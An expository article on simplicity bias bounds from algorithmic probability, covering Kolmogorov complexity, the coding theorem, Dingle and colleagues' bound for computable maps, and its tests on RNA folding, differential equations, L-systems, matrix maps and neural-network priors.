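# Simplicity bias bounds from algorithmic probability, for input-output maps and neural networks

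## Background: short descriptions, random programs and trained networks

Simplicity bias bounds are upper limits on the probability that a rule produces a given output when its input is picked at random. The rule might be the physics that folds an RNA sequence into a shape, or the procedure that turns a neural network's settings into the function it computes. The bound on each output depends on the length of its shortest description, so an output that needs a long description must be rare. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, a field that dates from the 1960s and measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned one of the field's central theorems into a bound that scientists can check against data. The same group later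 used the bound to argue about why neural networks do well on examples outside their training data.

### Short descriptions

A string of 10,000 zeros can be produced by a very short program, such as "print 0 ten thousand times". Most of that program is a fixed instruction, and the only part that gets longer with the string is the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits to write. For a string that records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin as 0s and 1s, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it, which takes 10,000 bits plus some overhead.

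The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that, run on a fixed universal machine, outputs x and halts. A universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory, and any general-purpose programming language can serve as one.

By the invariance theorem, changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a short argument for this. Putting a Java compiler written in Lisp in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a Lisp program for x. This program is longer than the Java one by the size of the compiler, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if one fixes a single string first and then chooses the two machines,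 the difference can be anything. Claims about K are therefore informative for long strings but have very little meaning for a single short string.

Very few strings are simple, as a counting argument shows. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1 binary strings shorter than m bits, so there are at most that many programs shorter than m bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^m strings have complexity below m. With m = n − k, this means that the share of the 2^n strings of length n with K(x) < n − k is less than 2^(−k). Among strings of 10,000 bits, fewer than one in a thousand has a program that saves more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million has one that saves more than 20. A fair coin gives every string of a given length the same chance, so the coin-toss string is almost certainly incompressible.

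Usually no one can say more than "almost certainly", because no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least m. The second program would need a fixed number of bits, c, for the routine that computes K, and about 2 log₂ m bits for the number m in Grünwald and Vitányi's encoding. A program of about c + 2 log₂ m bits would then print a string that needs at least m bits. This is a contradiction for large enough m, because c + 2 log₂ m is then less than m.

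One can still approximate K(x) from above by running every program in parallel and recording the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate can only improve, but one never knows when it has stopped improving, since some shorter program may still be running. In practice, people compress the string with an ordinary program such as gzip and count the bits. This can greatly overestimate K. The first million binary digits of π have a short program, but a standard compressor finds no repeated patterns in them, so its estimate is about as high as for a million coin tosses.

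### Random programs

If coin tosses produce the output directly, every string of 10,000 bits has probability 2^(−10,000), including the string of zeros. Ray Solomonoff proposed using the tosses as a program for a universal machine instead. A particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l), so the probability P(x) that the machine prints x is the sum of 2^(−l) over all programs that print x.

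That sum can diverge. There are 2^l bit strings of length l, each with weight 2^(−l), so each length can contribute as much as 1 to the total, and there is no maximum length. Vitányi (2012) notes in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* that for an ordinary universal machine the weights of the halting programs do add up to infinity, so they cannot be used as probabilities.

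The solution is to allow only prefix-free programs, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Suppose the only programs were 0, 10 and 110. The machine reads tosses one at a time and stops as soon as they form a complete program. If the first toss is 0, it stops there, and no other program begins with 0. The three programs are therefore mutually exclusive outcomes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8. By the same reasoning, the weights of any prefix-free set of programs add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). For a universal machine, the total is less than 1 because some sequences of tosses make it run forever.

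Prefix-free programs have to mark their own end, so printing an arbitrary string of n bits takes a program of about n + 2 log₂ n bits instead of n. For a string of 10,000 bits, that adds fewer than 30 bits. The symbol K normally refers to this prefix-free version of Kolmogorov complexity, and the counting argument holds for it unchanged.

The coding theorem connects the two quantities:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c),

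where c is a constant that does not depend on x. Up to that constant, each additional bit of complexity halves the probability.

The left-hand inequality has a short proof. The shortest program that prints x has length K(x) by definition, so random tosses produce it with probability 2^(−K(x)). Any other program that prints x can only add to the total, so P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)).

The right-hand inequality is harder to prove, because the proof must rule out a string that has no short program but has so many long ones that their combined probability is large. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) states the key fact that if k programs of length n print x, then some program of about n − log₂ k bits also prints x. For example, if 1,024 programs of 50 bits print x, their combined probability is 2^(−40), and some program of roughly 40 bits must also print x. Vitányi gives a full proof.

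Suppose the shortest program that prints 10,000 zeros on some machine is 60 bits long. A random program then prints the zeros with probability at least 2^(−60), but prints a typical string of 10,000 coin tosses with probability around 2^(−10,000). If we instead generated the string directly by tossing a coin for each digit, the two strings would be equally likely.

Solomonoff (1960 and 1964), Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966) arrived at program length independently and with different motives. Solomonoff was interested in prediction and wanted a starting probability for every possible sequence of observations. The theorem linking prefix complexity to probability is usually named after Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, and later authors cite Levin (1974), *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth) and Aspects of the Foundation of Probability*. Bauwens (2018), in *Information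 Distance Revisited*, traces prefix complexity back to Levin's 1971 dissertation, which the Soviet authorities rejected despite unanimously positive reviews. Only an extended abstract appeared at the time, and Levin (2010), *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, eventually made the text available in English. Péter Gács stated the link in a 1974 paper, but by Bauwens's account Chaitin (1975) was the first publication to contain the proof.

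### Three obstacles to using the theorem

The theorem concerns an idealized machine that runs arbitrary programs. Models of RNA folding and sets of differential equations are much more limited, and Dingle and colleagues name three obstacles to applying the theorem to them.

One is that K is uncomputable, so nobody can fill in the exponent.

The constant c is another limitation. The theorem guarantees that c is the same for every x but does not bound its size. If c were 100, the upper limit on the probability of a string with K(x) = 40 would be 2^60, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem is informative only for strings whose complexity is far greater than c, and many real systems have outputs too small for anyone to be sure of that.

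The remaining obstacle is that most maps of scientific interest are not universal machines. They are computable maps, which always finish and return an output, and each can do only one kind of thing. Even the easy half of the theorem, the lower bound, fails for them. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, explain that the proof needs an input of length K(x) that produces x, which a universal machine has by the definition of K. A folding rule accepts only RNA sequences, and it may have no efficient way of making some very simple shape, or no way at all, so that shape is rare or absent despite being simple. Dingle and colleagues could derive only an upper bound for computable maps.

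### Networks, training and priors

A neural network is a list of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed rule for combining them with an input. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute one particular function, and two different settings may give different functions or the same one.

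Suppose a network takes three yes/no inputs and outputs yes or no. There are eight possible input combinations, so the function it computes can be written as a string of eight bits, one for each output. There are 256 such strings and therefore 256 possible functions. The function that always outputs no is 00000000. Written this way, functions can be more or less complex, just as strings can.

Training usually starts from random weights and a training set of inputs with their correct answers. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of examples, moves each weight a small step in the direction that would lower the loss on that batch, and repeats with another batch, often many thousands of times. The generalization error, the fraction of wrong answers on inputs outside the training set, measures how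 well training worked. A network that fits its training set but does badly on other inputs has overfitted. Statisticians traditionally guarded against this by keeping the number of adjustable parameters small relative to the number of examples. Modern networks are often "overparameterized", meaning they have far more weights than training examples, yet they generalize well. The Oxford group became interested in neural networks because of this puzzle.

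The eight-bit example shows why it is a puzzle. Suppose the network is trained on five of the eight inputs, and the correct answer is no for all five. Each of the other three inputs could be answered yes or no, so eight different functions fit the training set perfectly, and the choice among them must depend on something other than the data. Sterkenburg calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm must come with restrictive assumptions, its inductive bias, which bring success in some circumstances and failure in others.

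Bayesian statistics expresses such assumptions as a prior, which gives each candidate a probability before any data are seen. For a network, the natural prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. To get the posterior for a training set S, one sets the probability of every function that contradicts S to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

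Suppose the prior gives the always-no function a probability of 0.10 and each of the other seven functions that fit a probability of 0.01. These probabilities sum to 0.17, which is the marginal likelihood P(S), the probability that random weights fit the whole training set. Dividing each prior probability by P(S) gives a posterior probability of 0.59 for the always-no function and 0.06 for each of the others. The ratio is still ten to one because all eight functions fit the data equally well.

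If always-no is the right function, a function drawn from this posterior is wrong on a given unseen input about 24 per cent of the time, since four of the seven other functions output yes there. With equal prior probabilities for the eight functions, the error would be 50 per cent. If the correct answers on the three unseen inputs were all yes, the same ten-to-one weighting towards always-no would raise the error to 76 per cent.

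These figures apply to drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. SGD instead updates the weights step by step, and the calculation does not guarantee that SGD finds each function as often as random sampling does.

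## 2018: an upper bound for computable maps

The prior probabilities in the eight-bit example were invented. To say anything about real ones, for networks or RNA shapes, we need a version of the coding theorem that works for maps less powerful than a universal machine. Dingle and colleagues published one in 2018. It combines a short proof that holds for every computable map with an educated guess about how to put numbers into the formula.

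### Looking up an output in a table

Let f be a computable map whose inputs are strings of n bits, and let P(x) be the fraction of those 2^n inputs that f sends to the output x. The conditional complexity K(x|f,n) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a machine that already has f and n stored. The proof consists of writing a program that prints x on this machine and measuring its length.

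The program begins by running f on all 2^n inputs and counting how often each output comes up, which gives a table of outputs and their probabilities. No computer could finish this for 100-bit inputs, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length, not its running time. The instruction to try every input is as short for 100 bits as for 10. The procedure would fail if a universal machine replaced f, because some inputs make the machine run forever and the table would never be complete.

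Next the program has to pick x out of the table. Shannon-Fano-Elias coding, a standard method in information theory, gives each output a binary codeword, and probable outputs get short ones. Lay the outputs side by side on the line from 0 to 1, each with a segment as wide as its probability. Write the midpoint of a segment as a binary fraction and keep the first 1 − log₂ P(x) digits after the point, rounding up if that is not a whole number. For a map with eight inputs and four outputs the result looks like this:

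| Output | Inputs | P(x) | Segment | Midpoint in binary | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.01 | 01 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.101 | 101 |
| C | 1 | 1/8 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.1101 | 1101 |
| D | 1 | 1/8 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.1111 | 1111 |

In this example the midpoints have exactly as many digits as their codewords. In general one has to cut the midpoint short, but this moves it by less than half the width of the segment, so it still identifies the right output. Every longer string of digits that begins with the codeword also falls inside the segment, so no codeword is the beginning of another, and a machine reading one can detect where it ends.

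The whole program is a fixed routine, which builds the table and looks up a codeword, followed by the codeword for x. Since K(x|f,n) cannot be greater than the length of any program that prints x,

K(x|f,n) ≤ 1 − log₂ P(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a number of bits that is the same for every x. Rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n)+O(1)).

An output that comes from one input in 1,024 has an 11-bit codeword. Those 11 bits plus the routine are enough to describe the output to a machine that has the map, however irregular the output looks. Frequent outputs have short codewords, so an output that has no short description cannot be frequent.

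### Removing the map from the exponent

This inequality is hard to use, because K(x|f,n) depends on the map as well as on x. Dingle and colleagues get rid of the map by comparing K(x|f,n) with the ordinary complexity K(x). Extra information never makes the shortest program longer by more than a constant, so K(x|f,n) ≤ K(x) + O(1). In the other direction, one can describe x from scratch by describing f, then n, then x with the help of both:

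K(x) ≤ K(x|f,n) + K(f) + K(n) + O(1).

Putting this into the bound gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+K(f)+K(n)+O(1)). K(n) is usually tiny, since n is just a number such as 200. If K(x) is 10,000 bits and K(f) and K(n) together come to 200 bits, they change the exponent by 2 per cent. If K(f) is instead 20,000 bits, the exponent is positive, so the bound is greater than 1 and does not constrain P(x).

The authors therefore restrict the bound to limited-complexity maps, for which K(f) + K(n) is much smaller than K(x) for a typical output once the outputs are long. The rules of RNA folding meet this requirement. They are the same for a molecule of 50 bases as for one of 5,000, so K(f) stays fixed while the outputs become more complex. For such maps the bound depends on x alone, apart from terms that matter less and less as x grows:

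P(x) ≲ 2^(−K(x)+O(1)).

### From a theorem to an ansatz

Everything up to this point is proved, but nobody can compute K(x) or knows the constant. The last step replaces K with a computable estimate K̃ and puts the unknown constants into two adjustable numbers:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b),

where a is positive and both a and b depend on the map but not on x. Dingle and colleagues call this their "central ansatz". An ansatz is a form that one assumes at the outset and justifies afterwards by how well it works, so the simplicity bias bound in its usable form is not a theorem.

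The proof does not carry over to the practical bound because a compressor can overestimate K but, up to a constant, cannot underestimate it. An overestimate in the exponent lowers the bound, so the practical bound can be stricter than the proven one. An output can then break the practical bound without contradicting any theorem. A value of a below 1 compensates if the compressor overestimates K in the same proportion for every output, but not if it is badly wrong about a few outputs and roughly right about the others.

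Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022) acknowledge this in *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*. They say they use algorithmic information theory to generate predictions, then test them in a regime where nobody has proved that they hold. They write that the O(1) terms "could in principle dominate", and that it is not entirely clear to them why the predictions work as well as they do. In their defence, they point out that physicists and computer scientists often prove a result for infinitely large systems and then apply it successfully to small ones. This is common practice, but it gives no reason to expect success for a particular map, so the case for the practical bound depends on tests. The unknown constants were disputed once the group applied the bound to neural networks.

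Most of the group's papers take K̃ from an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It cuts a string into words from left to right, and each word is the shortest stretch that has not appeared earlier in the string. Repetitive strings give a few long words and irregular strings give many short ones. With N_w for the number of words and L for the length of the string in bits, the estimate is

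C_LZ(x) = log₂(L) × [N_w(x) + N_w(x reversed)] / 2,

except that a string of only 0s or only 1s gets log₂(L).

The 2018 paper gives a suitable string to try this on. RNA researchers write a folded molecule as a row of brackets and dots, with a matching pair of brackets for two bases that bond and a dot for a base that does not. The structure (((...)))... has 12 bases: three on one side of a stem, a loop of three, three on the other side of the stem and a loose tail of three. Writing 00 for a dot, 10 for a left bracket and 01 for a right bracket turns it into the 24-bit string 101010000000010101000000. Read forwards, this splits into five words:

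1 | 0 | 10100 | 0000001 | 0101000000

The third word begins by repeating the alternation of 1 and 0 and ends at the 0 that breaks it. The fifth reaches the end of the string while still repeating earlier material, and it counts as a word all the same. Read backwards, the string splits into four:

0 | 000001 | 010100 | 00000010101

The average is 4.5 words and log₂(24) is about 4.58, so C_LZ is about 20.6. A string of 24 zeros gets 4.6. Without the exception it would get twice that, because the algorithm splits it into two words, a single 0 and then all the rest. The exception keeps the estimate in line with the true complexity of such a string, which grows only as log₂(L). Averaging over the two directions gives the measure more possible values, so it can distinguish strings that would otherwise tie.

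C_LZ is a poor estimate of the absolute number of bits for short strings. For example, a 24-bit string that splits into six words gets a C_LZ of 27.5 bits, more than the 24 bits needed to write it out. For small systems, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) therefore rescales the estimate so that the simplest output of the map has K̃ = 0 and the most complex has K̃ = log₂(N_O), where N_O is the number of possible outputs. The 2018 paper reports similar results with complexity measures other than Lempel-Ziv.

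### The constants a and b

One can often work out the slope a before collecting any data. Someone who has the table of outputs can always identify an output by its row number, which takes log₂(N_O) bits. K(x|f,n) therefore never exceeds log₂(N_O) by more than a constant, and the bound never falls much below 1/N_O. It should reach this lowest value at the most complex output. Setting b to zero, which Dingle and colleagues recommend as the default, and solving 2^(−a max K̃) = 1/N_O for a gives

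a ≈ log₂(N_O) / max K̃(x).

Their main RNA example uses molecules of 55 bases. With four kinds of base, there are 4^55, or about 1.3 × 10^33, possible sequences, and an earlier estimate put the number of structures these fold into at about 10^13. For the maximum complexity, they generated 250 random strings of 110 bits by joining the pairs 00, 10 and 01, and took the largest C_LZ among them. This gave a slope of a = 0.32.

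Since log₂(10^13) is 43.2, that slope implies a maximum K̃ of about 135, or roughly 20 Lempel-Ziv words. Singling out one of 10^13 structures takes only 43 bits, but the most complex of them has a C_LZ of about 135, and the slope converts between the two scales. Each additional unit of K̃ lowers the bound by 0.32 bits, so ten more units lower it by 3.2 bits, a factor of about nine.

The constant b was set using the highest probability among structures with the most common complexity value in the sample. This gave b = 3.2, which lowers the whole line by a factor of nine. With both constants in place, the bound is about 0.02 for a molecule with no bonds (110 zeros, K̃ = 6.8) and about 10^(−14) for the most complex structures. Only the height of the line came from sampled probabilities. Its slope came from counting outputs and measuring random strings.

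With the rescaled version of K̃, the maximum is log₂(N_O) by construction, so the formula gives a = 1. The bound then makes predictions with no fitted parameters, using the defaults a = 1 and b = 0. One can also use the formula to estimate the number of outputs, N_O, from a measured slope, but the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the slope. In the RNA case, an error of 0.05 in a changes N_O about a hundredfold.

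### Five conditions

Dingle and colleagues attach five conditions to the ansatz and consider limited complexity of the map the most important. Suppose a map sends half of its inputs to one string of 10,000 coin tosses. That string has probability 1/2 and complexity of about 10,000 bits. The proven bound still holds, because anyone who has the map can describe the string in a few bits. But any description of the map must contain the string, so K(f) is at least as large as K(x), and the step that removed the map from the exponent fails. Their counterexample is a map that multiplies a 32-bit input by a 32 × 32 matrix of random entries and keeps only the signs. It is strongly biased, but its most common outputs are no simpler than the others, because the 1,024 random entries determine which outputs are common.

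The map also needs redundancy, meaning far more inputs than outputs. If each output came from exactly one input, all outputs would be equally likely and there would be no bias to predict. The 55-base RNA map has about 10^20 sequences per structure on average, so some structures can have many more sequences than others.

The map must also have many outputs, a requirement called finite size. With eight outputs, the bound can only range from 1 down to about 1/8, and an unknown constant of a few bits would obscure this variation. RNA molecules of about ten bases show simplicity bias much less clearly than longer ones.

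The requirement of nonlinearity excludes maps that cannot be biased. Suppose f is linear on bit strings under addition modulo 2, so that f(p + q) = f(p) + f(q), and suppose f(p) = x. The inputs that map to x are then exactly the sums of p and a string that f sends to zero. Every output that occurs therefore has the same number of inputs as the zero string, and hence the same probability. This argument holds only if the input set is closed under addition. The total of two dice is a linear function of the two throws, but 7 comes up six times as often as 2 because each throw is limited to 1 through 6.

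Finally, the map must be well behaved, meaning it does not produce a large share of pseudorandom outputs. Suppose a map prints the first 10,000 binary digits of π for half of its inputs. This output has a short program, so a probability of 1/2 is consistent with the proven bound. But C_LZ would assign the digits a value above 10,000, and the practical bound would put their probability near zero. Dingle and colleagues noted in 2022 that encrypting the outputs of an otherwise suitable map would have the same effect, because every output would then look equally irregular under compression. They expect standard compressors to work reasonably well for systems with little computing power, such as machines with a small fixed memory, and to fail for systems powerful enough to generate many pseudorandom patterns.

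### The bound without the bias

A map that takes 200 bits and returns the first 100 satisfies the bound for every output but has no bias. Each of the 2^100 possible outputs comes from 2^100 inputs, one for each setting of the discarded bits, so every output has probability 2^(−100). For a typical output, K(x|f,n) is about 100 bits, so the bound is about 2^(−100), which matches the true probability. For the string of 100 zeros, K(x|f,n) is a few bits, so the bound is close to 1, far above the true probability.

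This map is linear, so the nonlinearity condition excludes it. But flipping the third output bit whenever the first two are both 1 makes the rule nonlinear while keeping it very short. This change only permutes the outputs, so each one still comes from 2^100 inputs. The modified map meets all five conditions and is still unbiased.

The bound therefore prevents a simple map from giving a high probability to an output that needs a long description, but the map may still spread its probability evenly. In the lecture slides *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, Louis (2025) reproduces a passage warning that the bound "does not force a map to be biased", along with the corollary that any bias must follow the bound.

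Unbiased maps also occur outside constructed examples. Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) studied several one-line equations applied repeatedly to a number. They found simplicity bias in the logistic, Gauss and sine maps but not in the Bernoulli and tent maps. All five have very short descriptions, so a short description does not explain the difference.

Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, writes that nobody understands why so many maps are biased. He offers an exact theory for one kind of map, a layered machine in which every node computes a yes/no function of all the nodes in the layer below. As the number of layers grows, the distribution of outputs becomes exponentially biased towards simple ones. The 2018 argument cannot give this kind of result because it does not use any details of how a map works.

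Even a strongly biased map need not produce simple outputs most of the time. *A brief note on simplicity bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the probability of one particular simple function from the total probability of all simple functions, as do Dingle and colleagues in their 2018 paper. Suppose that each output with a complexity of 20 bits is 1,024 times as probable as each output with a complexity of 30. By the counting argument, there is room for about 1,024 times as many outputs at 30 bits as at 20. If the map produces them all, a random input is about as likely to give a 30-bit output as a 20-bit one. More generally, a bias that halves the probability for each additional bit only offsets the doubling in the number of possible outputs.

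### Tight for most inputs, loose for many outputs

An upper bound would be of little use if most of the probability lay far below it. The proven version does not have this problem, and the proof is short. Let D be the set of outputs whose probability is at least c bits below 2^(−K(x|f,n)), so that P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n)−c) for each of them. Adding up over D gives

Σ P(x) ≤ 2^(−c) × Σ 2^(−K(x|f,n)) ≤ 2^(−c).

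The second step applies Kraft's inequality to the shortest programs for the different outputs. With c = 10, the outputs in D have a total probability below one in a thousand. A random input will therefore almost certainly produce an output whose probability is within ten bits of 2^(−K(x|f,n)), however many outputs have probabilities further below it.

For the practical bound, the sum is not guaranteed to stay below 1, because C_LZ values are not the lengths of prefix-free programs. In 2019 Dingle and colleagues added up the fitted bound over all outputs for three small maps and typically got totals between about 10 and 100. If the total is 100, outputs c or more bits below the fitted bound have a combined probability of at most 100 × 2^(−c). At least 90% of random inputs then lead to outputs whose probability is within a factor of 1,000 of the bound. That is informative for a map whose bound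 ranges from 0.02 down to 10^(−14), but a factor of 1,000 is a wide margin when estimating the probability of one particular output.

Suppose outputs are instead picked uniformly at random from the list of outputs. Their average probability is exactly 1/N_O, and the bound never falls much below that. In a strongly biased map, most inputs map to a few outputs, so the great majority of outputs have less than the average probability and lie below the bound, often far below. For the 55-base RNA map, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the structures account for more than half of the sequences.

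Many of the outputs far below the line are complex, but some are simple, because the computable version lacks Levin's lower bound. The 2019 paper partly fills that gap by looking at the inputs. To describe an input p, one can first describe the output x it leads to and then give p's position among all the inputs that lead to x. There are P(x) × 2^n of these, so the position takes n + log₂ P(x) bits:

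K(p|f,n) ≤ K(x|f,n) + n + log₂ P(x) + O(1).

Rearranged, this is a lower bound on the probability:

P(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x|f,n) − [n − K(p|f,n)] + O(1)).

The quantity in square brackets, called the randomness deficit, is the number of bits by which one can compress the input p. An output can lie 30 bits below the upper bound only if every input that leads to it is compressible by about 30 bits or more. Fewer than one string in 2^30 is that compressible, so the total probability of such outputs must be small, which agrees with the result from Kraft's inequality.

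The map that keeps half of its input fits this. Every input that gives 100 zeros is 100 zeros followed by 100 arbitrary bits. The most complex of these inputs can be described in about 100 bits, 100 fewer than its length. The output's probability, 2^(−100), is also about 100 bits below its upper bound.

This lower bound is harder to use than Levin's because it requires knowing the inputs that lead to an output, and finding them all usually means running the map on every possible input. It could therefore be tested fully only on small systems. The bound does show which simple outputs a map will rarely produce, which are those it can reach only from very special inputs. One example is a finite state transducer, a machine that reads a string bit by bit and writes another while switching among a fixed number of internal states. A long run of zeros followed by an equally long run of ones has a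 very short description, but to produce it the machine would have to count the zeros, which takes memory that grows with the string. The paper reports that this output had a low probability, even though other equally simple strings were common.

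## 2018 to 2025: tests on RNA, differential equations and other maps

In 2018 Dingle and colleagues tested the practical bound on four maps, from molecular biology, cell biology, finance and computer graphics. The rules of all four stay the same as the inputs and outputs get longer, which the limited-complexity condition requires.

### Four maps with short rules

For RNA, they drew 20,000 random sequences of 55 bases and folded each one with the Vienna package, a standard program that looks for the bonding pattern with the lowest energy. To get the probability of each structure they found, they used a second program that estimates how many of the 4^55 possible sequences fold into it. Counting how often each structure came up would not have worked, because there are about 10^13 structures and most of them never appear in 20,000 draws. The predicted line, with the constants a = 0.32 and b =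 3.2, ran close to the top of the resulting points, and the default b = 0 also did reasonably well.

Random sequences mostly fold into common structures, so the sample leaves out nearly all of the rare ones. A complex structure with a probability of one in a thousand would have shown up as a violation of the bound, but one with a probability of 10^(−10) where the bound allows only 10^(−14) could easily have gone unnoticed.

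The cell-biology test used a published model of the circadian rhythm, a cell's daily clock, with nine differential equations and 15 parameters. Each parameter could take eight values, from 0.25 to 2 times its original value, giving 8^15, or about 3.5 × 10^13, combinations. The team solved the equations for a million random combinations. For each, they tracked the concentration of the clock's final product over 50 time steps, recording 0 when it was falling and 1 otherwise. Most of the sampled points lay within a factor of 100 of the bound.

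The financial test used the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which models a quantity that drifts back towards its average while random noise disturbs it. Traders use it to decide when to buy (below the average) and when to sell (above it). The input is the noise, and the output is a 40-bit string recording whether the quantity was above zero at each step. The team sampled a million noise paths.

L-systems, which biologists introduced to model plant growth, are rules for rewriting a string of drawing instructions. The team ran every valid rule of up to nine symbols that starts from a single letter F and draws a branching shape without loops. They turned each shape into a string by tracing its branches and writing 0 for up and 1 for down. Since they ran every input, the output probabilities are exact.

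| Map | Share of outputs that take half the inputs | a | Source of a | b | Source of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, 55 bases | under 0.1% | 0.32 | formula, with an earlier estimate of the number of structures | 3.2 | read off the sample |
| Circadian rhythm | 2% | 0.31 | formula, with figures from the map's own outputs | 1.0 | fitted |
| Trading model | 0.6% | 0.60 | formula, since all 2^40 strings are possible | −4.38 | read off the sample |
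| L-systems | 3% | 0.13 | formula, with figures from the map's own outputs | 2.41 | read off the full results |

For the trading model and the L-systems, the team read b off the data at the most common complexity value, as it had for RNA. In all four tests, the team took b from the probabilities but did not fit a to them. Only the trading model's slope, a, was set without information from running the map. The trading model's b is negative, which raises the bound by a factor of 2^4.38, or about 21. With the default b = 0, the bound would have been too low by that factor at the most common complexity.

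The circadian and trading plots are also unreliable at low probabilities. An output that appears once in a million samples gets an estimated probability of one in a million, even if its true probability is far lower. In the trading model, the default line goes down to 2^(−40), about 10^(−12), which is too low to test with a million samples.

### Strong bias without simplicity

Dingle and colleagues used a random 32 × 32 matrix map, with entries of 1 or −1, as a deliberate counterexample. They ran it on a billion of its 4.3 billion inputs. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, so the map is about as strongly biased as the RNA map, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity.

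To see when simplicity bias appears, they needed a matrix whose complexity they could adjust. They used circulant matrices, in which the first row can be chosen freely and each later row is the row above it shifted by one place. Describing a random 32 × 32 matrix takes 1,024 bits. Describing a circulant one takes at most 32 bits for the first row, or fewer if that row has a pattern, plus a short instruction for filling in the rest.

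They generated 25,000 circulant matrices of size 20 × 20. For each one, they divided the average complexity of all its distinct outputs by the average complexity of the outputs that random inputs produce. This ratio is well above 1 when random inputs favour simpler outputs, and it was that high only when the matrix's first row was very simple. A first row of 20 random entries takes 20 bits to describe, as many as the output has, so the map is no longer much simpler than its outputs.

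A 32 × 32 circulant matrix with a simple first row showed simplicity bias, but the formula for *a* gave a poor slope, so the team had to fit *a* to the data. They suggest the slope was poor because a large fraction of the inputs led to a single output, the string of 32 zeros.

### Simple outputs that are rare

In all of these maps some outputs are simple and yet have low probability. The 2019 paper by Dingle and colleagues, which a journal published in 2020, attributed them to compressible inputs. To test this, the authors ran three small systems in full:

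- They folded all 4^15 (about a billion) RNA sequences of 15 bases, which gave 346 structures.
- They ran a randomly generated finite state transducer with five states on all 2^30 inputs of 30 bits.
- They went through all 2^24 settings of a perceptron, a network with a single unit. It had seven yes/no inputs, and its seven weights and one added constant took three bits each.

In all three, outputs further below the bound came from simpler inputs. Some of the generated transducers had no bias, but all the biased ones favoured simple outputs.

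Two of the RNA structures illustrate the effect:

| | Structure | K̃ of the structure | K̃ of its most complex input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `((.(.(...).).))` | 21.4 | 8.6 |
| B | `.((.((...)).)).` | 21.4 | 21.4 |

Both are symmetric and equally complex, but B is about 560 times as probable as A. Every bonded pair in B is directly beside another. A has two pairs that stand alone, which are much harder to form and occur only in specially ordered sequences.

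Treating the paper's lower bound as an equality and rescaling the results to add up to one gives an estimate of P(x) with no constants to fit. A and B have equal output complexity, but their input complexities differ by 21.4 − 8.6 = 12.8 bits, so the estimate makes B about 7,000 times as probable as A. That ratio is too high by a factor of about 13, but output complexity alone would have rated the two as equally probable. Over all outputs, taking the inputs into account reduced the scatter for RNA and the transducer, and less clearly for the perceptron.

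The estimate has little practical use, however, because anyone who has run the map on every input can count how often each output occurs. Its value is in explaining why some simple outputs are rare.

On eight maps, including the circadian, trading and L-system maps from 2018, the combined probability of outputs roughly halved with each additional bit they fell below the bound, as predicted.

### How much complexity alone can predict

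In 2022, Alaskandarani and Dingle returned to the rare simple outputs, using data from the transducer, RNA molecules of 35 bases, curves drawn by polynomials with random coefficients, and economic time series from the World Bank. When they plotted the logarithm of probability against complexity, the points from each data set filled a triangle with the bound as its sloping side. At low complexity, the points ranged from the highest probabilities in the plot to the lowest. They report the same shape in nearly every map with simplicity bias, and name a small system of tile shapes as perhaps the only clear exception.

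Patterns missed by the compressor don't explain why these outputs fall below the line, because a missed pattern would put an output above it. A coarse complexity measure can contribute, though, because it gives the same value to strings whose true complexities differ.

A biased coin shows how easily such outputs arise. If each of 16 tosses gives 1 with probability 0.7, the string of sixteen 1s has probability 0.7^16, or about 0.003, and the string of sixteen 0s has probability 0.3^16, or about 4 × 10^(−9). These are the most and least probable strings, and also the two simplest. Alaskandarani and Dingle suggest that many outputs consist of roughly independent parts and so behave somewhat like biased coin tosses.

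The time series are a less artificial case. Each is a string of 16 bits, and each bit records whether a value was above or below the series average. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s has the same estimated complexity as a string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, but is about a thousand times as probable. Any quantity that grows steadily produces the first pattern, whereas the second requires one very low value in the middle of high ones.

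Among outputs of equal complexity, those that switched more often between 0 and 1 tended to be less probable in the transducer, the time series and the RNA molecules. The polynomials showed no such trend, but at the complexity value examined, their outputs had only two different numbers of switches. The authors tentatively suggest that natural systems are biased against change because change often requires energy.

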